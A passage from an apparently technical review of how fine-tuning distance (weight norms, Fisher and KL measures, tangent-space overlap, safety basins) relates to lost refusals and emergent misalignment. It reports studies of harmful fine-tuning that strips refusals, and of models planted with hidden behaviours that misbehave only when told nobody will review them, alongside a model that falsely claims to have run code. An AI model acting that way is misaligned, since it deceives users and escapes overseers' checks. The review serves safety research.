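| 20% | 3.21 | 0.051 | 0.181 | 0.429 |

The approximation is close for the first change but far too low for the last. F is small because the starting model rarely gives the harmful reply, so it doesn't reflect how sensitive the model becomes once that reply is more common. This limitation is serious for emergent misalignment, where the rate of a behavior may rise from well under 1% to 20%.

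Something similar may explain why, in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), safety training reduced the largest Fisher values for refusals by a factor of about 100 in most layers. A model that refuses almost every time will have small Fisher values for refusals, since a slight change in the weights hardly alters a probability near 1. The reduction therefore does not necessarily mean that the model had become robust. After training on 100 harmless examples, the largest value in one final-layer matrix rose 11.2-fold for refusals, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. A Fisher matrix computed at the starting model can thus go out of date quickly.

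One remedy is to recompute F during training. *Fisher-Guided Progressive Parameter Selection for Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds up the squared length of each update, measured with F at that step, and derives an upper limit on the KL term in a PAC-Bayes bound. The limit includes a factor for how much the curvature has changed since the start, which is unknown before training.

Like KL, F depends on the prompts, so a developer needs off-domain prompts to compute the F relevant to off-domain behavior. F is also very large, since its number of entries is the square of the number of weights, so Springer and colleagues handled each weight matrix separately and compressed it to 4,096 dimensions, using 100 safe replies from a safety dataset. They then fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and computed an approximate vᵀFv for each run.

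With full fine-tuning, this score was higher for bad medical advice, risky financial advice and openly harmful data than for benign data, and a judge also rated the models trained on them more harmful. The exception was a set of 100 ordinary instructions, chosen because their gradients resembled those of harmful data, which made the models more harmful without clearly raising the score. With LoRA, the score had no clear relationship to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions that the original Fisher matrix doesn't capture, but they did not test this.

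### A bound on the unsafe rate

A bound on behavior itself needs only one further assumption. Let R(w) be the unsafe rate on Q for a model with weights w, and suppose R never changes by more than L per unit of weight distance. Then

| R(w₁) − R(w₀) | ≤ L × ‖w₁ − w₀‖

In an appendix to their work on restoring safety, Latif and colleagues argue that a model's unsafe rate can change by at most the distance its weights moved multiplied by a Lipschitz constant, L. If L were 0.01, a model that moved 5 units could change its unsafe rate by at most 5 percentage points. Unlike the PAC-Bayes bounds, this bound applies directly to behavioral change on off-domain prompts.

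They did not estimate L, and they warn that it can be large. L has to cover the worst direction at every point in the region, so measurements in a few directions can give a minimum for L but not a maximum. The Countdown results give such a minimum for accuracy, which is also a rate between 0 and 1. GRPO raised accuracy by 54 percentage points over a distance of 1.00, so L for accuracy must be at least 0.54. Evolution strategies covered a distance of 87.28, and over that distance even the minimum L gives a bound of about 4,700 percentage points, though a rate can change by at most 100.

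An upper limit on L has to come from theory. Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues (2020), in *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning*, prove one for the outputs of a simple feed-forward network with m layers. Leaving out a factor for the activation function, the relative change in the output on any input is at most

κ²ᵐ × [ Πⱼ (1 + ‖ΔWⱼ‖/‖Wⱼ‖) − 1 ]

where the norms are Frobenius norms. Here κ is a limit on how unevenly any of the matrices, including the changes, stretches its inputs (the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest). If 16 layers each change by 1%, the bracket is 0.17. With κ = 1 the output can change by at most 17%, but with κ = 2 the factor in front is about 4.3 billion.

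The theorem gives no bound at all for LoRA. A low-rank change has no effect on some inputs, so its smallest stretch is zero and κ is infinite.

Real networks are less extreme, but depth still matters. When Bernstein and colleagues perturbed the weights of networks trained to recognize digits, the loss and gradient of a 16-layer network grew roughly exponentially with the relative size of the change. They grew much more mildly in a 2-layer network.

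Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, rules out a finite L. Suppose a model assigns 50.1% probability to refusing a prompt and 49.9% to a harmful reply. Under greedy decoding, a tiny weight change that swaps these probabilities raises the unsafe rate on that prompt from 0% to 100%. If the model samples replies according to their probabilities, the rate rises by only 0.2 percentage points.

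Greedy outputs can change even when the weight distance is zero. Latif and colleagues ran the same OLMo 3 weights twice with the same greedy settings, and only 63% of the replies on one safety benchmark and 55% on another were identical. The unsafe rate on the first benchmark was 3.9% in one run and 3.0% in the other. Tiny numerical differences in the computation may have changed which token was most probable.

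### Identical networks can be far apart

A large change in weights can also leave behavior the same. Bernstein and colleagues introduce their theorem with a network that has two weights, f(x) = a·b·x. This network returns its input unchanged both when a = 1 and b = 1 and when a = 100 and b = 0.01, yet the two sets of weights are about 99 units apart.

The same distance can also change the output by different amounts. Adding 0.01 to b raises the output by 1% in the first version and by 100% in the second. Dividing each change by the weight's original size helps here, because it gives 1% and 100%, which match the changes in output.

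Larger networks can also compute the same function with different weights. For example, multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the function unchanged. In LoRA, doubling B and halving A leaves the product BA unchanged, so it can change a distance measured on the two factors but not one measured on their product.

Fisher-weighted distance solves this only for small changes. In the two-weight network, the distance is almost zero when a increases slightly and b decreases to match. But it relies on a local approximation to the change in the product a·b, which is bΔa + aΔb. For the move from (1, 1) to (100, 0.01), this approximation gives 99 − 0.99, or about 98, although the product doesn't change.

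Two fine-tunes of the same model usually start from the same weights, so comparing them may be fairer than this example suggests, especially if they use the same optimizer. But a threshold such as "no more than 5 units" cannot be applied from one architecture to another without further evidence.

### An experiment with anchored weights

If a shorter distance always meant a smaller change in behavior, pulling the weights back toward the starting model during training would reduce the change. Latif and colleagues tried this while training VibeThinker-3B, a small open reasoning model, to be safer. They used evolution strategies with 30 prompts, half harmful and half benign, and rewarded refusals of the harmful requests and helpful answers to the benign ones. They included a system prompt with safety instructions during training and removed it for the test.

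One version used anchored weight decay, which changes the update to

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + αgₜ − αλ(wₜ − w₀)

where gₜ is the direction suggested by the rewards and λ is the strength of the pull toward the starting weights w₀. With their settings, each update removes 0.5% of the distance covered so far. The other version set λ to zero and was otherwise the same.

| Model | Unsafe rate | Accuracy on 200 math problems |
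|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15.4% | 93.0% |
| Trained without the anchor | 13.8% | 91.5% |
| Trained with the anchor | 9.9% | 92.5% |

The unsafe rates come from 200 harmful prompts with eight sampled replies each. The anchored model's behavior improved, and it changed more than three times as much as the unanchored model's.

Latif and colleagues did not measure the weight distances, so it is not certain that the anchored model stayed closer to the starting model. If the updates in both runs had the same maximum length, the paper's formulas give an upper bound on the distance after 150 updates that is about 30% lower with the anchor than without it. If the anchored model did stay closer, its behavior changed more than the other model's even though its weights moved less.

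It is unclear why the anchor helped. Latif and colleagues use a simple model of noisy updates to illustrate how it limits random movement. With their settings, however, the model predicts that the anchor shrinks the random part of the movement by 28% and the consistent, useful part by 30%, so it does not selectively filter out noise. They suggest that the anchor may preserve internal representations related to safety, but have not tested this.

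They trained each version only once, so another random seed might give a different result. The 95% interval for the difference between the two versions, 1.6 to 6.1 points, reflects variation between test prompts but not between training runs. The finding also may not carry over to other training methods, since Mukherjee and colleagues tried weight decay with LoRA and it worked mainly by limiting learning.

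### The safety basin

Researchers can also study distance without any training, by adding noise to the weights and checking when the model stops refusing harmful requests. Peng, Chen and colleagues did this in *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) with four open chat models from the Llama, Mistral and Vicuna families. They picked random directions, scaled the change in each layer to a fraction of that layer's Frobenius norm, and gave the resulting models 80 harmful requests.

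Refusals hardly changed until the noise reached a certain size, and then they collapsed almost at once. Peng and colleagues called the safe region around the starting weights a "safety basin". Performance on tests of math, history and policy declined gradually as the noise increased.

Springer and colleagues' analysis helps explain why small random changes have so little effect. They prove that a short random step of length η has an expected KL of about η²/2 times the average eigenvalue of F. Suppose a model has a billion weights, and F has an eigenvalue of 10 in ten directions and zero in all others. The local formula gives a KL of 5 nats for a step of length 1 along one of the ten. A random step of the same length has an expected KL of only 0.00000005 nats, because almost none of it falls in those ten directions.

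Fine-tuning doesn't move the weights in random directions. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on ten harmful examples, and the share of 520 harmful requests it complied with rose from 0.2% to 85.2%. When they used 100 harmful and 100 safe examples and trained for twice as many epochs as the harmful-only runs, the rate was still 0.2%. They attribute the difference to the first model leaving the basin and the second staying inside it. But the basin is by definition the region where the model refuses harmful requests, so this describes the two results without predicting them.

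The VISAGE score is meant to predict how risky it is to fine-tune a model before any fine-tuning is done. It averages the model's safety margin over random changes to its weights of up to half of each layer's norm. Llama 2 scored 85.32 and Vicuna scored 73.26. After training on ten harmful examples, Vicuna complied with harmful requests somewhat more often than Llama 2 did (89.2% of the time). This is weak evidence that the score predicts risk, since it compares only two models, and both lost most of their refusals.

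The shape of the basin also depends on the prompts. Small random changes to the weights made some versions of Llama 2 much safer than the original on jailbreak prompts, which people design to get around refusals. Changes of the same size had almost no effect on responses to ordinary harmful requests. However, there were only six jailbreak prompts for this model.

Later work found that the basin is much narrower in some directions than in others. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) moved Llama 2 along the difference between its aligned and unaligned versions, and the model stayed safe over a wide range. A much smaller move along directions learned from harmful data made it unsafe. They attribute this to the harmful directions being almost perpendicular to the alignment direction. That can't be the whole explanation, because random directions in such a large space are also almost perpendicular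 to it, and Peng and colleagues found that moving along those was fairly safe.

The starting model also matters, because the same distance may be harmless for one model and disastrous for another with nearly the same refusal rate. *LoX*, a 2025 paper on low-rank extrapolation, describes an aligned Llama 2 model as being in a narrow valley, from which even benign fine-tuning can push it into unsafe behavior. Moving the model further along its safety direction before fine-tuning put it in a flatter region. The same fine-tuning then pushed it in the same direction, but it remained safe. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) repeated the random test on a fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 model and found that refusals could withstand more noise after a safety repair.

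### How many weights a behavior needs

Models that behave alike in tests can also need different amounts of training to show a particular behavior. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, use this difference to look for hidden behaviors, which appear only in contexts an auditor might not think to test. They train a model on examples that openly show the suspected behavior, but update only a random fraction of its trainable parameters. They then divide the resulting behavior score by the score after training all of those parameters.

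Five models built from Qwen3-8B behaved badly only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review their replies. Ten standard attacks could not distinguish these models from controls without this behavior. After training that updated 5% of the parameters, each of the five showed its hidden behavior more strongly than its control did.

The method also worked for behaviors nobody had planted. Google's Gemma 3 27B model tends to express apparent emotional distress, but only after several turns of conversation. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the parameters on examples of distress, they got results comparable to those from training all of them. Teaching Gemma to answer in Greek or to fill its replies with references to birds required training at least 25% of the parameters.

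A larger Qwen model was already known to falsely claim, on certain unusual prompts, that it had run code. At 5% of the parameters, this behavior reached 0.64 of its full-training score. An extensive prompt search had found neither angry outbursts nor recommendations of hard drugs in the model, and both stayed at 0.00.

The fraction of parameters does not measure how far the weights move, since a few weights can move far or many can move slightly. In the Gemma and larger Qwen experiments, it is also a fraction of the LoRA parameters, not of the whole model. Still, the results suggest that an equally limited update can produce one behavior almost fully and another not at all, depending on what the starting model already tends to do.

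The fraction of parameters has to be in the right range, because the model learns nothing with too few and the difference disappears with all of them. One of the five planted behaviors, leaving tasks unfinished, was hard to bring out at 5% even in the model that had it. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with other auditing tools in a realistic setting. An auditor needs to suspect a hidden behavior to write the training examples, but doesn't need to know which prompts trigger it.

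## Direction of movement and overlap with other tasks

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and its output on an off-domain prompt changes by 10 for each unit that a moves and by 0.1 for each unit that b moves. Moving a by 0.1 then changes the output by 1, which is ten times the effect of moving b by a full unit.

The training data determines which weight moves. Suppose the output on one dataset rises by 1 per unit of weight a and doesn't depend on weight b, the output on another rises by 1 per unit of b and doesn't depend on a, and fitting each dataset requires a rise of 1. Both runs fit their data and end up at a distance of 1 from the starting model, but the off-domain output changes by 10 when a moves and by 0.1 when b moves. Predicting this difference requires knowing whether the weights that affect the output on the training data also affect the output on the off-domain prompts.

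### Tangent-space overlap

In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues formalize this idea as a theorem for models with numerical outputs trained on squared error. They measure spillover as half the average squared change in the model's outputs on Q, which is a function-space distance on off-domain inputs.

The theorem uses two definitions. The Jacobian J(x) is the amount the output on input x changes per unit of change in each weight. For a model with one output, it is a list with one number per weight, and for the off-domain prompt above it is (10, 0.1). The fine-tuning tangent space is the set of all weight changes that are sums of multiples of the training examples' Jacobians. Gradient descent moves within this space at first, because each step is a sum of those Jacobians, weighted by the model's error on each example.

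The population tangent kernel K is the average of J(x)ᵀJ(x) over inputs from Q. If outputs change linearly with the weights, vᵀKv is the average squared change in off-domain numerical outputs after a weight change v. The Fisher matrix gives the corresponding measure for changes in output probabilities.

The tangent-space overlap γ connects the two. Its square is the smallest value of vᵀKv over all unit-length changes v in the fine-tuning tangent space. In the two-weight example, γ is 10 for the dataset that depends on a and 0.1 for the dataset that depends on b.

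The argument is easiest to follow for a linear model, f(x) = w·x, whose Jacobian at x is just x. Let r be the list of errors on the training examples before fine-tuning, and let J_S be the matrix whose rows are the training examples' Jacobians. To fit every example, the weight change v must satisfy J_S v = −r. Gradient descent finds the shortest such v, which lies in the tangent space, so by the definition of γ

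spillover = ½ vᵀKv ≥ ½ γ² ‖v‖²

Now let σ be the most that J_S can stretch a vector of length 1. Then ‖r‖ = ‖J_S v‖ ≤ σ‖v‖, so v must be at least ‖r‖/σ long. Substituting this gives

spillover ≥ ½ ( γ‖r‖ / σ )²

### Why a short move can still spill over

Weight distance does not appear in the final inequality. If every Jacobian were 100 times larger, the weights would only have to move a hundredth as far to fit the same data. But γ and σ would also be 100 times larger, so the minimum spillover would be the same.

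Stopping early or penalizing distance reduces spillover, but it also reduces what the model learns. In the run that moved a, stopping at 0.5 halves both the off-domain change, from 10 to 5, and the intended change, from 1 to 0.5, so the off-domain change is still ten times as large as the intended one.

*The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* reports a similar pattern in trained models. Under fixed training conditions, loss on a narrow task and broader generalization followed a single curve. Many methods for stabilizing training mainly changed how fast a model moved along that curve. Runs that moved about the same Euclidean distance could generalize very differently.

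In a neural network, the Jacobians change as the weights move, so training can leave the original tangent space and outputs may not respond linearly. Awasthi and colleagues prove that both effects shrink at least as fast as the square of the initial errors, whereas the main change in output shrinks only in proportion to them. If the initial errors are small enough, the same inequality therefore holds with a smaller constant in place of ½. How small they must be depends on γ, on how quickly the Jacobians change, and on how evenly J_S stretches its inputs. The theorem also requires that no training example's Jacobian be a linear combination of the others. Because the theorem already assumes that the weights move only a short distance, a short move can't prevent the result it proves.

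This result is a lower limit on change, whereas the bounds in the previous sections were upper limits, so a low γ does not imply low spillover. Because γ describes the least disruptive direction in the tangent space, one extra training example with no off-domain effect can bring it to zero, even if the other examples spill over as much as before. As Awasthi and colleagues note, the theorem gets weaker as the dataset grows.

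The theorem probably does not apply as stated to the medical fine-tuning run. It requires far fewer training outputs than weights, and a language model has an output for every token in its vocabulary at every position in a reply. With 5,400 replies of 50 tokens each and a vocabulary of 150,000, there would be about 40 billion outputs, several times the number of weights in a 7-billion-parameter model. The theorem also assumes training on squared error, while language models are trained on cross-entropy.

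The overlap also doesn't distinguish good advice from bad, because the tangent space depends on the starting weights and the training inputs but not on the target answers. Two datasets with the same questions and opposite answers would have the same γ, and their lower limits would differ only through the initial errors r. This is only roughly true of a language model, because its input at each step includes the reply so far. Sound medical advice might well have a smaller r, since an aligned model already gives mostly sound advice. But spillover includes any change in output, even an improvement.

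### Experiments with controlled overlap

Awasthi and colleagues tested the theory on a linear model, a two-layer network, and a single attention layer followed by a small network. They trained each model on inputs from two populations, A and B, using a random "teacher" network to generate the labels. Then they fine-tuned it on 8 to 100 examples from A with shifted labels and measured how much its outputs on B changed. They averaged each result over 40 trials.

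In one set of experiments, the inputs from each population lay near a six-dimensional subspace, and the two subspaces shared between zero and six directions. With 32 fine-tuning examples, spillover in the linear model rose from 0.0026 with no shared directions to 0.1555 with six, and in the attention model from 0.0062 to 0.1493. The tangent-space overlap computed from the Jacobians also rose.

They also added a penalty on squared distance from the pretrained weights. In the attention model, the weights moved much less, but spillover was still large when the subspaces shared most of their directions.

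Another set of experiments tested whether fine-tuning changes behavior more on inputs closer to the training examples. The inputs for A and B had the same mean, but B's were more spread out and so further from the training examples on average. Spillover on B increased with this distance, so closeness was a poor predictor of spillover.

This result is not very surprising, because multiplying an input to a linear model by 10 also multiplies the change in its output by 10, so more spread-out inputs necessarily show more spillover. In Awasthi and colleagues' formula for this case, the lower limit is proportional to B's variance. The number of common directions, which is also a measure of input similarity, predicted spillover well. The experiments are therefore evidence against Euclidean distance between inputs as a predictor of spillover, but not against every measure of input similarity.

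The experiments used the Adam optimizer, which rescales the update to each weight and so can leave the tangent space immediately. The pattern appeared anyway, which is encouraging. However, these models are tiny compared with any language model, and Awasthi and colleagues say that language models need a separate, more detailed study.

### Safety as a small set of sensitive directions

Springer and colleagues apply a similar idea to language models and safety. They define alignment on a skill, such as refusing harmful requests, as the average log-probability the model gives to ideal replies, and alignment loss as the fall in this average after fine-tuning. If the starting model is already ideal, this loss equals the forward KL on the alignment prompts, which are off-domain for most fine-tuning datasets.

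For a small weight change v, the loss is therefore about ½vᵀFv, where F is the Fisher matrix computed on those prompts. The sensitive subspace is spanned by the d eigenvectors of F with the largest eigenvalues. When the other eigenvalues are close to zero, only the part of v inside this subspace affects alignment.

Fine-tuning on ordinary datasets for unrelated tasks sometimes weakens refusals. Random changes to the weights would be safe because they hardly enter this subspace, so Springer and colleagues conclude that real updates must be more structured.

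Some updates point into the sensitive subspace from the start, and the alignment loss then grows with the square of training time. Springer and colleagues argue that even when a task's initial gradient points away from the subspace, the curvature of the fine-tuning loss can bend the training path into it.

### The fourth-power law

Treat gradient descent as a smooth path, so that the weights move at velocity −g, where g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss. The gradient itself changes along the path. If H is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss, the path accelerates at rate Hg, and after a short time t

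w(t) − w₀ ≈ −t g + ½ t² Hg

If g has no component in the sensitive subspace, movement inside the subspace comes only from the second term and grows with t². Alignment loss depends on the square of that movement, so it grows with t⁴, and doubling the training time would multiply it by 16.

This effect appears in the two-weight model when both weights start at zero and the fine-tuning loss is −b − 0.2ab. At first the slope along a is zero, so training moves only b. As b increases, the slope along a becomes negative (−0.2b), and training starts to increase a as well. With the earlier sensitivities (10 for a and 0.1 for b), the off-domain output changes as follows.

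| Training time | Off-domain change from b | Off-domain change from a |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 4.1 |

A check at time 0.05 would suggest that b causes most of the off-domain change, but by time 2, a causes about 20 times as much as b.

Springer and colleagues call the general version the Alignment Instability Condition. It requires that a few directions account for nearly all of F, that the initial gradient be almost perpendicular to them, and that Hg have a component in them of size at least c after weighting by the square root of F. They state that, under these conditions, alignment loss early in training is at least of order t⁴. The leading term is c²t⁴/8.

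The theory's most questionable assumption is that the starting model is already optimal. Suppose the ideal model always refuses a request, the starting model refuses it 90% of the time, and the fine-tuned model refuses it 99% of the time. The forward KL from the starting model is 0.144 nats, which would be a loss under the theory. The true alignment loss is ln(0.90/0.99), or −0.095, so fine-tuning improved alignment.

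An appendix replaces this assumption with a weaker one, that alignment loss is at least ½vᵀFv minus an error that shrinks with the cube of v's length. But this bound must hold for small changes in every direction, including any that would make the model refuse more reliably. The starting model must therefore still be at least a local optimum, which seems unlikely for real models because they often become safer with further training.

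The theory also assumes smooth gradient flow over a short time, whereas real fine-tuning takes noisy steps on small batches, usually with an optimizer such as Adam. It also requires the initial gradient to be almost exactly perpendicular to the sensitive directions, because any remaining component moves the weights along those directions in proportion to t. At short enough times, this is larger than a movement proportional to t².

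The proof also has a gap. The formula ½vᵀFv has an error that can grow with the cube of v's length, and v grows in proportion to t. The proof therefore gives a lower bound of c²t⁴/8 minus some multiple of t³. When t is small, t³ is much larger than t⁴, so the bound is negative and uninformative. When t is larger, the local approximation may no longer hold.

A small change to the two-weight example shows that the gap matters. The fine-tuning loss stays the same, but the off-domain output becomes a − 0.1b². At the start only a affects this output, so a is the sensitive direction, and training moves into it as before. By time 1, a has reached 0.100 and 0.1b² has reached 0.101, so they almost cancel. The output has changed by only about 0.001, while the local formula predicts 0.1. Alignment loss depends on the square of the output change, so it is about 10,000 times smaller than predicted, and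 it grows with the eighth power of time. Another appendix adds a condition on how fast the sensitive directions rotate. That condition excludes this example, but the main result doesn't include it.

Springer and colleagues did not test the fourth-power law. They did not vary the training time in any experiment, or measure c or the angle of the initial gradient. They cite earlier reports of models that seemed stable for several steps and then quickly lost their refusals, but many other curves would look just as sudden. A direct test would be to save the model at many points in training and plot alignment loss against time on logarithmic axes. The slope should be about 4 if the law is right, and about 2 if the gradient points into the sensitive directions from the start.

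They checked whether a few directions dominate F and found that its eigenvalues fell off sharply. Part of the drop may come from the sample size, because a matrix built from the gradients of 100 replies can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues.

### The Overlap Score

Springer and colleagues computed an approximate vᵀFv for each fine-tuning run and called it the Overlap Score. To test whether it predicts harm, they gave 520 harmful requests to each fine-tuned version of Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate the replies from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). The average ratings were as follows.

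| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, full | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random instructions | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 random math problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 selected instructions | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
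| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful replies | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Under full fine-tuning, the score clearly separated every risky dataset from the benign ones except the selected instructions, even though these were about as damaging as the medical advice. Springer and colleagues suggest that the compression may have added too much noise, or that the instructions, which came from a general dataset called Alpaca, were too varied.

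The random math problems are another difficult case because they were in the benign group, where overlap was substantially lower, yet they brought the fully fine-tuned Qwen model to 3.42, not far below the 3.86 from bad medical advice. For this model, low overlap did not reliably mean that refusals were intact. The same problems brought Llama only to 1.38.

With LoRA, the score did not clearly predict harm, and Llama's harmfulness ratings ranged from 1.10 to 4.89. Two of those runs were rated 1.10, slightly below the rating before fine-tuning. This is hard to reconcile with Springer and colleagues' statement that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness.

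Even where the score works, it is unclear how much of its success comes from direction. Doubling the length of v multiplies vᵀFv by four, so a dataset that moves the weights further will have a higher score even if its direction is no worse. Springer and colleagues do not compare the score with plain weight distance. Dividing the score by the squared length of v would isolate the effect of direction.

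The test also covers only part of off-domain behavior. The safe replies used to compute F come from a safety dataset, and the outcome is compliance with harmful requests, so the dataset and the outcome are closely related. Malicious answers to innocent questions might depend on different directions.

### Runs that moved about the same distance

Comparing runs that moved about equally far separates the effect of direction from that of distance. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for general abilities in *Drift-Constrained Optimization*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 2.8 million translation pairs in more than 100 languages, using several methods that restrict the update in different ways. They measured the forward KL from the starting model, the change in translation quality from four languages into the others, and the change in average score on tests of math, programming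 and reasoning. The starting model averaged 42.2 on those tests.

| Method | Forward KL (nats) | Change in translation score | Change in general score |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, medium | 0.09 | −0.2 | −11.0 |
| Train the bottom 16 layers | 0.10 | −10.0 | −3.1 |
| LoRA | 0.11 | −6.3 | −7.7 |
| Train the bottom 4 and top 8 layers | 0.12 | +3.3 | +0.1 |
| Train the bottom 4 and top 16 layers | 0.22 | +5.6 | −3.4 |
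| KL penalty, weak | 0.23 | −0.3 | −23.6 |

At a KL of about 0.1, the change in general score ranged from a slight gain to a loss of 11 points. At about 0.22, one model lost 3.4 points and another lost 23.6. KL already gives more weight to directions that affect outputs more, yet models with similar KL still differed this much, so a better measure of distance does not replace knowing the direction. One reason for the differences is that KL adds up every kind of change in the replies, whether or not it affects the test scores.

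The paper's subtitle, *Only Direction Matters in Fine-Tuning Instruct Models*, claims more than these results show. Distance was misleading for comparing different methods, but within each method that Yuan and colleagues ran at several settings, a larger KL went with a worse general score. As they weakened the KL penalty, the KL rose from 0.05 to 0.09 to 0.23, and the drop in general score grew from 3.4 to 11.0 to 23.6 points. Training more of the top layers had the same effect, though a much weaker one. Both methods showed the same pattern in the larger Qwen3-14B.

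Paul (2026) found a similar pattern for safety in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*. Paul trained LoRA adapters for Llama-3.2-3B with direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to prefer one of two replies. One group learned to prefer the more harmful reply and another the less helpful reply, with otherwise identical settings. In a pilot comparison of six runs, the two groups had the same weight norms after the same number of steps. But the models trained to prefer harmful replies complied with 26.6% of harmful requests on average, compared with 15.3% for those trained to prefer unhelpful replies and 11.2% for those trained on good replies.

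Longer training raised the weight norms in both the group trained on harmful preferences and the group trained on unhelpful ones, but the compliance rate clearly rose only in the harmful group. Paul could perfectly separate the two groups by the shape and direction of their weight changes, but the groups had only eight and six members. A classifier trained on them also failed on LoRA adapters made by a different method, rating every one of them healthier than the preference-trained ones.

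Even if we know that an update lies in sensitive directions, we may not be able to tell whether it is harmful. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for directions specific to safety in five Llama and Qwen models. They extracted the strongest directions of the weight difference between each base model and its aligned version. Then they fine-tuned each aligned model on math problems or on harmful replies and kept only the part of each update that lay in those directions. For comparison, they kept an equally large part in random directions.

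Updates from math problems improved math more along the alignment directions than along random ones, and updates from harmful replies likewise made the model more harmful. When Ponkshe and colleagues trained on a mixture of math and harmful examples and then removed the alignment directions from the update, math accuracy fell faster than when they removed random directions. Harmfulness fell at about the same rate whichever directions they removed. The model seems to be easy to change in general along the alignment directions. If the same is true of the Fisher directions, which Ponkshe and colleagues did not test, a high Overlap Score would indicate a large change but not whether it is for the worse.

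### What it costs to measure direction

Computing plain weight distance requires only the two sets of weights, while computing tangent-space overlap requires gradients on both the training prompts and the off-domain prompts. At 16-bit precision, one gradient for a 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes, so storing gradients for the 5,400 medical questions would take about 76 terabytes, even with only one output per question.

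Random compression makes this manageable but adds noise. After compression to 4,096 dimensions, the measured overlap between an update and a sensitive direction has a typical error of about 1/√4096, or 1.6%, of the product of their lengths. Weaker overlaps could be lost in this noise, even though they may be much larger than expected by chance in a matrix with millions of weights. Tracking curvature as well would require computing the product Hg along the sensitive directions, and Springer and colleagues consider this kind of second-order analysis too computationally demanding at present.

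Like F, K requires a choice of off-domain prompts. Nobody has to judge the fine-tuned model's replies to those prompts, which saves some work, but a behavior that appears only on prompts outside the chosen set could still go unnoticed. Tangent-space overlap has the advantage that a developer can compute it before fine-tuning, whereas the Overlap Score needs the finished weights. A cheaper option that is also available before fine-tuning is to compare the model's internal activations on training and evaluation prompts, as Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) do in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*

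## Distance between outputs, and what it guarantees on other prompts

Fine-tuning affects users only through the replies it changes, so comparing two models' outputs directly avoids some of the problems with weight distance. For example, the two-weight networks that were about 99 units apart have identical outputs, so their output distance is zero. But outputs depend on inputs, so output distance is defined only for a specified set of inputs.

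### Function-space distance

Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, defined the distance between two networks f and g by

‖f − g‖² = E[ |f(x) − g(x)|² ]

where the average runs over inputs x from a stated distribution. They specify that this is a distribution of actual data and not a uniform one over all possible inputs. The choice can decide the answer. The functions f(x) = x and g(x) = x² are at distance 0 if the inputs are 0 and 1, and at distance 4.5 if the inputs are 2 and 3.

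Benjamin and colleagues trained three small image networks from different random weights. The networks started far apart in weight space and moved further apart, but in function space they started at about the same point and at first followed almost the same path. For most of training, the distance a network moved in weight space from one epoch to the next was negatively correlated with the distance it moved in function space. A network's distance from its initial weights did rise with its distance from its initial function, although the ratio between the two changed during training. This last comparison is the closest to fine-tuning, so weight distance may still be informative within one run.

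A few hundred examples were enough to estimate the function-space distance to within a few percent, so measuring it takes little computation. But that accuracy applies to the average, and we can learn little from a few hundred images about a kind of image that makes up one in 10,000 of the data.

### KL per token and per response

Researchers usually measure the distance between two language models' outputs with KL divergence. Its formula sums over every possible reply, and there are infinitely many, so in practice researchers draw replies from the first model and average the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for each reply (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025, *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*).

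This estimate is correct on average, but it is noisy and can be negative. In the earlier case, fine-tuning raises the probability of a harmful reply from 1% to 20%, and the reverse KL is 0.429 nats. Each harmful reply in the sample contributes ln(0.20/0.01), or 3.00, and each harmless one contributes ln(0.80/0.99), or −0.21. A sample of ten replies contains no harmful ones about 11% of the time, and the estimate is then −0.21.

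A better method uses the fact that a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of a reply is the product of its token probabilities, so the log ratio for the reply is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens. Averaging over replies gives a formula that *Sparse but Critical* (2026) states as a lemma:

KL(p, q) = Σₜ E[ KL of the next-token distributions at position t ]

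The expectation is over the text so far, which must be sampled from p, the first of the two models. Amini and colleagues compute the next-token KL exactly at each position of a sampled reply and sum the results. No term in the sum can be negative, and they prove that this estimate is never noisier than the simple one.

Suppose the first token decides whether a reply is harmful, with the same probabilities of harm as before, 1% for the starting model and 20% for the fine-tuned model. Suppose the rest of the reply differs by 0.5 nats after a harmful start and 0.1 nats after a harmless one. The reverse KL for the whole reply is then 0.429 + 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.1 = 0.609 nats. If the later differences are the same in both directions, the forward KL is 0.181 + 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.285 nats. The difference after a harmful start has a weight of only 0.01 in the forward KL because the starting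 model rarely begins a reply that way.

KL per response is the total over all tokens, and KL per token is that total divided by the number of tokens. For a 200-token reply they differ by a factor of 200, so a reported "0.1 nats" could be a very small change (if per response) or a large one (if per token).

### A guarantee for judged behavior

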